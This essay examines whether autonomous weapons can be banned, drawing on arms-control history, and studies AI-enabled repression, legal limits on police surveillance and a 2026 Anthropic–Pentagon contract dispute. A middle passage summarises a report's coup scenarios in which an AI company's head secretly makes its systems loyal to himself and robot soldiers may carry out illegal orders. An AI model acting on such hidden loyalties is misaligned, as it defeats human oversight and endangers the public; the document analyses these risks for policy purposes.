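Armies therefore do not yet seem to depend on autonomous weapons that target people, although some depend heavily on drones that could become such weapons. This makes a ban on these weapons alone more feasible than one that would also cover missile defence. But each improvement that lets a drone keep flying through jamming makes it easier to add the last step, choosing the target.

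### What made earlier bans succeed or fail

To judge whether autonomous weapons can be banned, we can compare them with weapons that states have tried to ban before. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington, did this in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They examined why some attempts to control weapons succeeded and others failed.

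They distinguish between states' desire for a limit and their ability to keep one. States are more likely to want a limit if the weapon gives little military advantage, or if it seems horrible because it is cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising. They are more able to keep the limit if everyone understands exactly what it forbids, governments can make their own forces comply and can check on one another, and only a few countries need to take part. None of these factors guarantees a result, but together they explain why some bans have held much better than others.

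The history of chemical weapons shows why a clear line matters. In 1899 several powers promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine into the French trenches. German officials could argue that they had kept the promise, because a cylinder is not a projectile. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 removed that excuse by forbidding any use of poison gas in war. The economist Thomas Schelling later observed that enemies can agree on "no gas" much more easily than on "some gas", because nobody has to say how much, where, or against whom.

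The armies fighting in Europe did not use gas against each other on any large scale in the Second World War, although they had plenty of it. They feared retaliation, and gas was of limited use against troops with masks. But Italy used it in Ethiopia, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. Most of the victims had no gas to use in return. A 1993 treaty also bans making and holding chemical weapons, and provides for inspections of chemical plants. Nearly every state has joined, and members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The ban did not stop Syria, which joined in 2013 and went on killing people with nerve gas, but few armies now train to fight with gas.

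The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union, one of the first countries to sign it, secretly broke it. Its weapons programme expanded to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Other governments suspected the truth, but the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it only in 1992.

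The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is a strong argument against trusting states to comply just because they signed, but it is weaker evidence that the ban was pointless. Most countries never built biological weapons, and no state is known to have used them on a large scale since the treaty. That may be partly because germs are poor battlefield weapons, since they act slowly and can infect the army that releases them.

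Blinding lasers are the closest precedent in some ways, because the CCW itself banned them. Armies lost little by agreeing, since a laser that blinds soldiers does little that a rifle can't, and they could keep lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. The protocol forbids only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. An equally narrow rule for autonomous weapons might forbid only those designed to target people.

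Anti-personnel landmines had more military value, and five countries have recently left the treaty that bans them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal.

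The first camp can fairly cite these departures as evidence that fear of a stronger neighbour can lead states to abandon a ban. But about 160 states remain in the treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia. The treaty also achieved something before the departures, since the Baltic states were bound by it for some twenty years and in that time laid no mines that their own children might have stepped on.

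The table applies most of Scharre and Lamberth's factors to these cases, but the ratings are rough and not theirs. Autonomous weapons have two rows because their ratings depend so much on the target.

| Weapon | Military value | Revulsion | Clear line? | Can others detect a breach? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Limited | High | Yes, since 1925 | Often | Nearly universal ban, several breaches |
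| Biological | Low | High | Yes | Rarely | Nearly universal ban, one vast secret breach |
| Blinding lasers | Low | High | Fairly | Rarely | Ban largely observed |
| Anti-personnel mines | Moderate | High | Yes | Use, often | Most states joined, some have left |
| Autonomous, against missiles and radars | High | Low | No | Rarely | No ban |
| Autonomous, against people | Disputed | High | No | Rarely | No ban |

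Autonomous weapons that shoot down missiles would be hard to ban because armies want them, few people find them horrible, and nobody could easily tell whether a navy had given them up. A ban on all autonomous weapons would have to include these, so it is probably out of reach for as long as missiles remain a threat.

Weapons that hunt people look more like the weapons that states have banned. Many people find them repugnant, and remotely piloted drones are still a fair substitute. But autonomous weapons are becoming more valuable as jamming spreads. A ban on them would also draw a less clear line than a ban on gas, because a person can take part in a strike to any degree, from choosing the victim to failing to press a stop button. And many countries would have to join. According to Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, whom NPR quotes, individuals and criminal groups can already buy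 or build some autonomous weapons, so even governments that kept a ban would have to stop others on their territory from breaking it.

### Why dual-use weapons resist inspection

Autonomous weapons do worst in the detection column, and a theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explains why. Nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, but their article *Dual Use Deception* (2023) argues that this doesn't in itself prevent arms control. The prospects for arms control depend, they argue, on how dual use changes the information an inspector needs and the information an inspection gives away.

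One part of this is *distinguishability*, or how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. Satellites can count missile silos, which are hard to mistake for civilian buildings. By contrast, a fermentation tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, so inspectors have to enter the facility, take samples and read records to tell how it is being used.

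The other part is *integration*, or how widely a technology is spread through a country's armed forces and economy. If only one isolated factory uses it, the government can let inspectors in without revealing much else. But when thousands of companies and every branch of the army use it, inspectors looking for violations will also see a lot of secret work that the treaty permits. A government may then refuse inspection even though it is obeying the treaty.

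States have the most trouble agreeing to limit a technology when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is widely used in both the armed forces and the economy. They need intrusive inspections to catch cheating, but those inspections could reveal more than they are willing to expose. In 2001, for example, after years of talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the inspections would expose its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets without catching determined cheats.

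Chemical weapons were easier to ban, even though chemical plants are widespread. Nerve agents such as sarin have practically no civilian use, so finding a stock of one is nearly proof of a breach. Inspectors could focus on listed chemicals, and negotiators worked out ways for plants to cover unrelated equipment.

Autonomous weapons are closer to the biological case. Whether a drone waits for human approval before firing depends largely on its software, which an army can change after inspectors leave. Image-recognition software is also common in cars, phones and warehouses. A foreign inspector who read a drone's code might learn how to jam the drone or hide a tank from it, so even an army that always kept a person in control would have good reason to keep inspectors out.

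This makes rivals like the United States and China very unlikely to reach a verified agreement to give up the *capability*. Rules on *use* have sometimes worked with much weaker verification. The landmine treaty has no standing inspectorate, but mines leave craters, fragments and injured people, so researchers can publish which armies lay them. Drone strikes also leave wreckage, and if investigators recover a drone with no radio or cable for controlling it, they know that nobody approved the strike in its last minutes. They would still need the drone's memory to find out whether a person had set the target before launch, because it could have flown to fixed coordinates on its own, as a simple missile does.

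Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states could also limit a weapon's observable physical features or behaviour rather than its code. For example, a treaty might forbid small armed drones that have no means of receiving an order to stop. An inspector could check for a receiver without reading any software. Finding one wouldn't prove that a person was supervising the drone, but the rule would make a drone that hunts with no link to a human illegal to own and fairly easy to identify after capture.

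### A treaty without the major powers

States have twice banned a weapon by negotiating outside the CCW, which requires consensus. In 1996, after CCW members had agreed only to restrict landmines, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other governments to return to Ottawa in 1997 to sign a complete ban. Most of them did not have to worry about a veto, because the organisers let any government join that accepted the aim. In December 1997, 122 states signed. Norway began a similar process in February 2007 for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Negotiators agreed on the text 15 months later, in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch mentioned the same period in Geneva when she dismissed the American proposal of five years.

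The CCW's parties have not prohibited another type of weapon since they banned blinding lasers. They did agree on a protocol about clearing unexploded munitions in 2003, so the Guardian's report is slightly too harsh when it says the CCW has adopted no new law on weapons in 30 years.

A treaty blocked by a few countries can still be adopted by a vote in the UN General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine countries that have such weapons has joined. Adopting a treaty is therefore quite feasible, but getting the countries that matter most to obey it is much harder.

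Rauf thinks supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW, but that their decision depends on what it produces by 2028. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready for negotiations outside it. But some states that support negotiations want to keep them in the CCW. South Africa warned in September against moving them, and Brazil called the CCW the best path, though it said the aim could not wait indefinitely. Panama wanted to explore using Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties have a conference called to consider a new protocol. The 70 parties that support negotiations are enough for that, although states have always adopted the protocols by consensus.

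Many diplomats doubt that an outside treaty would be worthwhile. In 2021 some said that a ban by dozens of countries would be of little use if none of them made the weapons. Singapore argued in September that a binding instrument would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities. This objection is correct for a country that fears an attack, and the Baltic states' withdrawal from the landmine treaty suggests that frightened governments will reason this way.

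The objection is less convincing about a treaty's effect on the weapon itself. The United States never joined the ban on cluster munitions, but Textron, the last American company making them, stopped in 2016. It cited falling orders and a political climate that made foreign sales hard to get approved. Customers and investors had come to see the weapon as a liability. The effect has limits, since the United States sent cluster munitions from its old stocks to Ukraine in 2023, and both sides in that war have used them.

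A treaty of this kind would probably affect the market for autonomous weapons less than the market for cluster bombs. A cluster bomb factory has no civilian customers, so it closes when armies stop buying. Makers of cameras, chips and recognition software would keep selling to civilians, and a buyer could assemble an autonomous weapon from their products. The treaty would have more effect on companies that sell finished weapons, especially those in member states, and on governments that want to keep buying from them.

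A country can have autonomous weapons and enemies and still support a treaty. LB.ua reports that Ukraine, which depends on drones more than almost any other country, supported a new protocol or was willing to accept one. This position makes sense because a rule that left strike decisions to people would match what Ukrainian manufacturers expect to build anyway. But if the treaty also banned anything that helps drones get through jamming, Ukraine would have a strong reason to stay out.

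Whether such a treaty protected people from their own government would depend on its wording. Members of the landmine treaty promise never to make, hold or use mines "under any circumstances", which covers peacetime and the police as well as war. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons in the same form would bar a member's own riot police from having or using them, even if Russia and the United States never signed. The chemical weapons treaty offers less protection because it forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it.

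## Does failure on weapons carry over to repression?

To carry out repression, rulers need people to read intercepted letters, arrest organisers, guard prisons and, in the worst case, fire on crowds, and any of these people can refuse. Autonomous weapons matter to repression mainly because they can replace the people who might refuse to shoot. A country that buys them only to fight invaders may therefore also make repression easier at home.

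### How refusal stops a ruler

In February 1986 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, sent helicopters against a rebel camp in Manila that crowds of unarmed civilians were protecting. The pilots landed inside the camp and joined the rebels, and Marcos fled the country the next day.

In their 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth tried to measure how much such defections matter. They collected 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. When a government responded with violence, defections in its security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chance of success. They counted only large-scale failures to carry out orders as defections, so a few deserters did not qualify.

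Many campaigns won without defections, which occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. In many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe, for instance, officials and other civilians may have changed sides even though the army did not.

These figures probably make refusal look more reliable than it is. The data omit movements that governments crushed before anyone abroad heard of them. Soldiers may also defect because they think the government is about to fall, so defection may partly result from a movement's success. Stephan and Chenoweth had expected nonviolent methods to make defection more likely, but found no significant effect. They later expanded the article into a book of the same title (Chenoweth and Stephan 2011) and published corrections to its tables in April 2026, which is another reason not to rely on exact percentages.

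The more force machines supply, the more people have to refuse orders before a ruler fails to put down an uprising. Suppose he needs 60 units of force and has 100 people who supply one unit each. If 41 of them refuse, he has 59 units left and fails. If machines supply another 40 units, he needs only 20 of his people, so 81 have to refuse before he fails. If machines supply 60 units, he can put down the uprising even if everyone refuses.

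If each person decided independently by tossing a coin, the chance that at least 41 out of 100 would refuse is about 97%, and the chance that at least 81 would is less than one in a billion. But real soldiers watch one another, and when a few units change sides the rest often follow. If nearly everyone refuses once refusal begins, 81 refusals may be almost as likely as 41. In that case, machines make a decisive difference only when they supply nearly all the force the ruler needs.

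He could also dismiss people as the machines arrive, using surveillance to help him choose the most trustworthy ones to keep. With 40 units of machines and 60 people, 41 refusals would again stop him, but they would have to come from the 60 people he trusted most instead of from all 100.

Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups extends the argument from soldiers to everyone else a government depends on. If AI could do the work of officials and the wider workforce, a general strike would lose much of its effect. In one of the report's scenarios, a government facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots would carry out an illegal order. In another, the head of an AI company secretly makes its systems loyal to himself, and the army later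 buys robots that those systems designed. The plotters might not need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

The report is about AI far more capable than today's, including robots that can fully replace soldiers, so this part of the argument is a forecast. The evidence that rulers have depended on people is much better than the evidence that they will soon be able to do without them. Drones need maintenance, fuel and spare parts, and the people who provide these can refuse too.

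Machines could strengthen refusal if their makers trained them to reject unlawful orders. In the example, if the 40 machine units refuse to fire on civilians, 41 human refusals are enough again. Bribes and threats to family, which can sway soldiers, would not work on machines. But a ruler who controls the software can replace it, which is easier than changing the convictions of 40 soldiers. Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no one person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. It accepts that a powerful leader might remove many such safeguards, but thinks that one person alone could not remove them all.

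### What face recognition has done for Chinese police

We already have evidence on surveillance, so we don't have to rely on forecasts. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studies whether face recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest, and whether the government's purchases help the companies that make the technology.

The researchers combined 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. From these they picked out the contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with China's 7,837 face-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system in 2018 that had to cover at least 30 million people. The researchers then compared prefectures, the administrative level below the province, from one quarter to the next.

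Police bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), police contracts rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to unrest rather than anticipating it.

But fast-growing cities may have both more protests and bigger police budgets, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to separate out the effect of unrest. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy software. Using only the differences in unrest that such weather predicted, they found a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

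Weather also let them test whether face recognition reduces unrest. They measured how much protest-friendly weather increased unrest in places with more and less of the technology. Simply comparing later unrest in those places would have been misleading, because the police buy face recognition where they expect trouble. Where the police had one standard deviation more of it, the weather's effect was about a quarter smaller. Where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect was about half as large. For example, if good weather would normally raise the number of protests in a prefecture from 8 to 12, it would raise the number to 11 with the extra software, and to about 10 with the extra cameras as well.

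Face recognition bought by schools, hospitals and other agencies made no clear difference, which suggests that the effect was not due to local governments being richer or better run. Police departments that bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new officers worked at desks. This is an early and modest form of what the refusal argument predicts, because with fewer officers on the street, fewer people can choose not to act.

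The evidence that police buy face recognition because of unrest is stronger than the evidence that it reduces unrest. Some versions of the test for reduced unrest gave results that were significant only at the 10% level, so chance is harder to rule out. Police who buy a lot of software may also have become stricter in other ways, and news reports miss some protests. Beraja and colleagues say their results do not mean that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

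The study also bears on whether repression makes a country stronger against its rivals, a question left over from the first position. In the two years after winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some were for shops and other private customers. These companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract in such a place came from another kind of agency. Police contracts bring money and large amounts of data, such as video from street cameras, and a company can use what it learns in other products.

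Competition explains a state's desire for good face recognition much better than its use of the technology on dissidents. Competition might still push states towards repression if repression produces better AI companies, but police contracts in places without much unrest also led to more commercial software, though perhaps somewhat less. A government that wants a strong AI industry can therefore get much of the benefit without suppressing protest, for instance by giving companies data about traffic or disease.

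### Who buys surveillance AI

Other governments can buy the technology without developing it. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215.

China was about 22 percentage points more likely to export face recognition AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while the United States showed no such tendency. Both results are relative to trade in other advanced products, such as robots and genetic equipment, because poorer countries buy less advanced technology of every kind. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more face recognition AI from China in years of unrest, while mature democracies did not.

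Those purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of elections, for example because the government harassed the opposition. The cameras may not have caused the decline, since a ruler trying to stay in power may buy cameras and rig the election as parts of the same plan. But when mature democracies bought Chinese surveillance AI, the researchers found no decline in their elections, even though these countries made more import deals overall. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies averaged about 18 deals each, compared with between 8 and 9 for autocracies and weak democracies.

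This is some of the best evidence against the claim that the technology's arrival determines how a government will use it. But a measure of elections would not detect a police force that tracked one minority while every vote remained fair. The data on deals also come from public announcements, include sales to private companies, and have prices for only about 5% of the deals.

Exporters' ability to deny the technology to repressive governments would be limited, because China already sells to 83 of the 100 largest economies, so most buyers have another supplier. Other countries' export laws could still affect a large part of the trade, since Chinese companies made only about 15% of the deals. Export controls would work better for the most advanced AI, which fewer countries can make.

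### What language models have added so far

Both studies end before language models became useful to the police. Police can use face recognition to identify who attended a demonstration, and they can use a language model to analyse what those people wrote to one another and guess which of them will organise the next one.

Most of the evidence that governments are trying this comes from leaks and company reports. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese database of about 133,000 texts for training a language model to flag sensitive material. The texts included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Older censorship software mostly searches for forbidden words, so writers can evade it with puns or allusions, but a language model can often detect the allusions.

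In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that seemed to belong to people connected with the Chinese government. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone built the system. In February 2026 OpenAI described another user, apparently from Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign to silence critics abroad. The reports said hundreds of people were running thousands of fake accounts. If that is accurate, the campaign still relied on a large staff, and AI helped with the paperwork.

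The Guardian reported in March 2025 that an Israeli military intelligence unit was building a language model from intercepted Palestinian conversations so that officers could ask it questions about particular people. It was unclear whether the unit had started using the model. Palestinians in the West Bank cannot vote out the government that watches them, so competitive elections do not necessarily protect everyone a country rules.

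These cases are good evidence of intention but weak evidence of effect. Beraja and colleagues estimated how much face recognition reduces protest, but nobody seems to have done the same for language models. A company can also report only on its own customers, so OpenAI's reports would not include a police ministry that runs an open model on its own computers.

### Why restraint at home works differently

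Repression is harder to restrain than an arms race for two reasons. Fear of retaliation can keep rivals to a weapons treaty, but foreign governments lose little when a ruler tracks his own dissidents, so they have little reason to retaliate. They also can't deter him by threatening to do the same to their own citizens. If our government promised to stop spying on its citizens only as long as the neighbouring government did the same, the neighbour would have no reason to care whether ours started again.

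AI-enabled repression is also harder to inspect than the use of weapons. An air strike leaves wreckage, but a search of a million messages leaves only a log, which belongs to the agency that made the search. The victim may never find out that the search happened. If the police arrest someone at an airport, she and her lawyer may not know whether an officer recognised her or a computer predicted where she would go.

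But a country doesn't need a foreign government's consent to restrain its own police, and it doesn't become easier to invade when it stops spying on the opposition. A judge can also order the police to hand over the log, which no foreign inspector could do.

| | Limits on weapons between states | Limits on repression at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has to agree** | Rival governments | A parliament or a court |
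| **Who can check** | Foreign inspectors, if the state admits them | Judges, auditors and journalists, if they are independent |
| **Who can punish a breach** | Other governments | Courts, voters and parliament |
| **Main weakness** | A powerful state stays out | The ruler controls the people who should restrain him |

Two of the obstacles from Geneva, the veto and the fear of a rival, mostly disappear at home. Three others remain, because the technology still benefits its user, relies on civilian parts and is hard to inspect. Whether domestic institutions can overcome these obstacles depends on how independent those institutions are.

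### What the law has stopped, and what it has missed

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious test of such limits. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes that are on a fixed list and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police can start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

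Under these rules, police could scan a railway station to find a murder suspect but not to find out who had joined a peaceful march. A government could still stretch the exceptions. Sabotage is on the list, for example, so prosecutors might charge climate protesters who had shut down a pipeline with sabotage.

The word "live" leaves a larger gap, because police can film the march and run the recognition software the next day. The Act has weaker rules for these later searches, which require a link to a crime and approval within 48 hours. The EU has postponed those rules to December 2027, along with the Act's other duties for high-risk systems. For someone who fears losing her job for attending a demonstration, it makes little difference whether police identify her that afternoon or the next morning.

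The Act also doesn't apply to systems that governments use exclusively for national security or defence. An intelligence service can therefore use AI in ways the Act forbids for the police, although other law still applies to it. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised it. But the court accepted that states may use bulk interception if they have enough safeguards.

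Hungary soon tested the Act. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law allowing police to ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attending was punishable only by a fine, so live recognition would have broken the EU's rules, but the police could claim that they would search photographs afterwards. In June a huge crowd marched through Budapest, and the police later said they would not fine the marchers. The size of the crowd probably protected them more than the AI Act did. That protection could weaken if software let the police identify 100,000 people and write to each of them with little work.

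Courts have also stopped systems outright. The Dutch government used a program called SyRI, mainly in poor neighbourhoods, to combine people's tax, benefit, housing and other records and flag possible fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the program chose people. The government stopped using it and did not appeal. SyRI was used to look for fraud, but a program that combines everyone's records could also be used to look for political opponents.

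The same article did not protect Nikolay Glukhin, who in 2019 rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found him a few days later, apparently with the metro's face-recognition cameras, and a Russian court fined him. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. Russia had left the Convention by then, and it kept the cameras. The Dutch and Russian governments had both agreed to the article, but the Dutch government complied because its own courts could force it to.

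Even where courts are independent, a ruling may change how police use a system without ending its use. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its rules and resumed using the technology. British police scanned about 4.7 million faces in 2024, roughly twice as many as the year before.

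New Orleans shows how a ban can fail. The city council prohibited police from using face recognition in December 2020, then relaxed the ban in 2022 to allow searches for suspects in violent crimes, but not live tracking. In May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that officers had been receiving live alerts for about two years from a private network of more than 200 cameras. When a camera recognised someone on a watch list, an app sent the person's location to officers' phones. The alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests, and the police had not told the council about them, although the law required it. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the report appeared.

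The ban was still useful. It gave journalists something to expose, and the police paused the practice because it was probably illegal. The ban's main fault was that the council relied on the police to report their own searches. If the company that ran the cameras had also had to send its records to an auditor, the council could have found out about the searches in the first month.

American federal agencies have found a legal way around a limit on location tracking. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get records of a person's past movements from a phone company. But many apps sell their users' locations to data brokers, and agencies can buy the data from the brokers. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it had bought. In a report released in 2023, advisers to the director of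 national intelligence warned that such data could identify everyone who had attended a protest.

In April 2024, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to require a court order for these purchases, but the Senate did not pass the bill. Until recently, agencies had too few analysts to look closely at most of the data they could buy. AI removes much of that limit, which is why purchased data became an issue in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over domestic surveillance. AI also makes surveillance the most immediate of the four tools Amodei fears, because the data is already for sale and an agency needs no new weapon to use it.

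Legislatures can also restrict suppliers. A 2008 Illinois law lets people sue companies that collect their face data without consent. Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-search service, settled a case under this law in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. But Clearview could still sell to police outside Illinois, so the settlement protected people better from employers and shops than from the government.

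### When the abuser is a private person

A government has less reason to leave gaps in a law against abuse by private persons, because it is not trying to restrain itself. The clearest recent example concerns software that turns ordinary photographs of people into nude or sexual images. From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act bans AI-generated intimate imagery of people who have not consented, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

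The ban can't reach people who download an open image model and run it at home, where no regulator will see it. But most people who use these tools want something quick and easy. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that offered to undress people in photographs. The sites had attracted more than 200 million visits in six months, and several later went offline. Suppose that in one region 1,000 teenagers would use such a site if it took a few seconds, but only 20 of them would install a model. Closing the sites would prevent 98% of the cases, even though all the teenagers could still get the technology.

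This contradicts step 3 of the argument, if step 3 means that nobody can reduce abuse once the technology exists. It is less reassuring about abuse that takes only one determined person. A man who wants to humiliate his former wife may well be among the 20. For her, the police and the courts matter more than rules for websites, because they can punish him afterwards.

### Where the inference holds

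AI-enabled repression is nearly impossible to prevent in an established autocracy. Courts and parliament will not stop the ruler, and foreign governments can do little except limit what he buys and help people protect their communications. But this is not because the Geneva talks failed to ban autonomous weapons. China was already using AI to watch the Uyghurs during the talks, and even a complete ban would have left its cameras in place.

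The inference is least certain in weak democracies. Their governments tend to buy Chinese surveillance AI when people are protesting, often while elections are becoming less fair. Yet many of these countries still have some independent judges, a few newspapers and an opposition that could win. Requiring a court to approve each search could matter a great deal there if the rule is in place before unrest begins, because a frightened government is unlikely to accept it afterwards.

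In mature democracies, failure to ban autonomous weapons does not mean that AI-enabled abuse is unavoidable in most police work, as the Dutch case shows. That conclusion is closer to true for intelligence agencies, which are often exempt from the strictest rules, and for people who cannot vote for the government that watches them, such as foreigners.

Failure to ban autonomous weapons could still lead to repression in these countries, because a later leader could turn drones bought to fight invaders on his own cities. Ordinary law gives some protection. The United States, for example, has restricted the army's role in policing since 1878, but the president can override the restriction by invoking the Insurrection Act. A stronger safeguard would limit how many machines one person can command. With a limit of 20 in the earlier example, the ruler would still need 40 people to cooperate, and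 61 refusals would stop him.

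## Can the companies that build AI hold limits of their own?

A government that wants AI for war or surveillance often has to buy it, so the companies that build it can also refuse. In 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon in a dispute over contract terms on both autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans.

### The clause and the two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but never for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not regard these limits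 as a security risk at the time and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in force.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made this a general policy in a memo of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, and wrote that the military needed models "free from usage policy constraints" on lawful operations. Defense One (2026) explains that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard for force in general, rather than a higher one for machines. Hegseth also wanted new models deployed within 30 days of their public release, and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully behave as its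 makers intend.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit because the law had not caught up with AI. His example was the records of Americans' movements and web browsing that agencies already buy without a warrant. A model could combine them into a profile of each of the 50,000 people at a demonstration.

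Hegseth's main reason was about who decides how the military uses AI. In a post reproduced in Jacob_Peacock (2026), *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*, he demanded unrestricted access "for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused Anthropic of trying to strong-arm the military. At a meeting on 24 February he called the company's worries "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department.

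The practical stakes may have been small. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that, as far as it knew, its exceptions had not affected any government mission. OpenAI, which was negotiating with the Pentagon at the same time, reported that officials considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If both accounts are right, Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over uses the Pentagon might want later.

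Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has since said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, in a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description is broader than the court's account, in which Anthropic was insisting on only two restrictions by the end of the talks.

### Unreliable, or wrong in principle?

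Amodei rejected mass domestic surveillance in principle, as incompatible with democratic values, whereas his objection to autonomous weapons was practical. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models are too unreliable to control them. He offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable, and says it did not accept.

An objection based on reliability no longer applies once the technology becomes reliable enough. Suppose a model mistakes a civilian for a fighter once in 200 cases, and engineers reduce this to once in 200,000. Anthropic would lose its main reason for refusing, yet the weapon would be more useful to a ruler who wanted to fire on a crowd, because it would carry out his orders more dependably. Amodei's other condition would still apply. He said such weapons need oversight and "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", but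 did not specify what those would be. This fits his January essay, in which he would let democracies have such weapons under oversight. Anthropic's position is therefore not a permanent refusal.

The objection to surveillance will not lapse in this way, but it covers only mass surveillance of Americans, and Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work. Anthropic's exception does not protect a French journalist whose messages an American agency intercepts.

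### From the deadline to the courts

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

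Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that defence contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. In early March he designated the company under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts.

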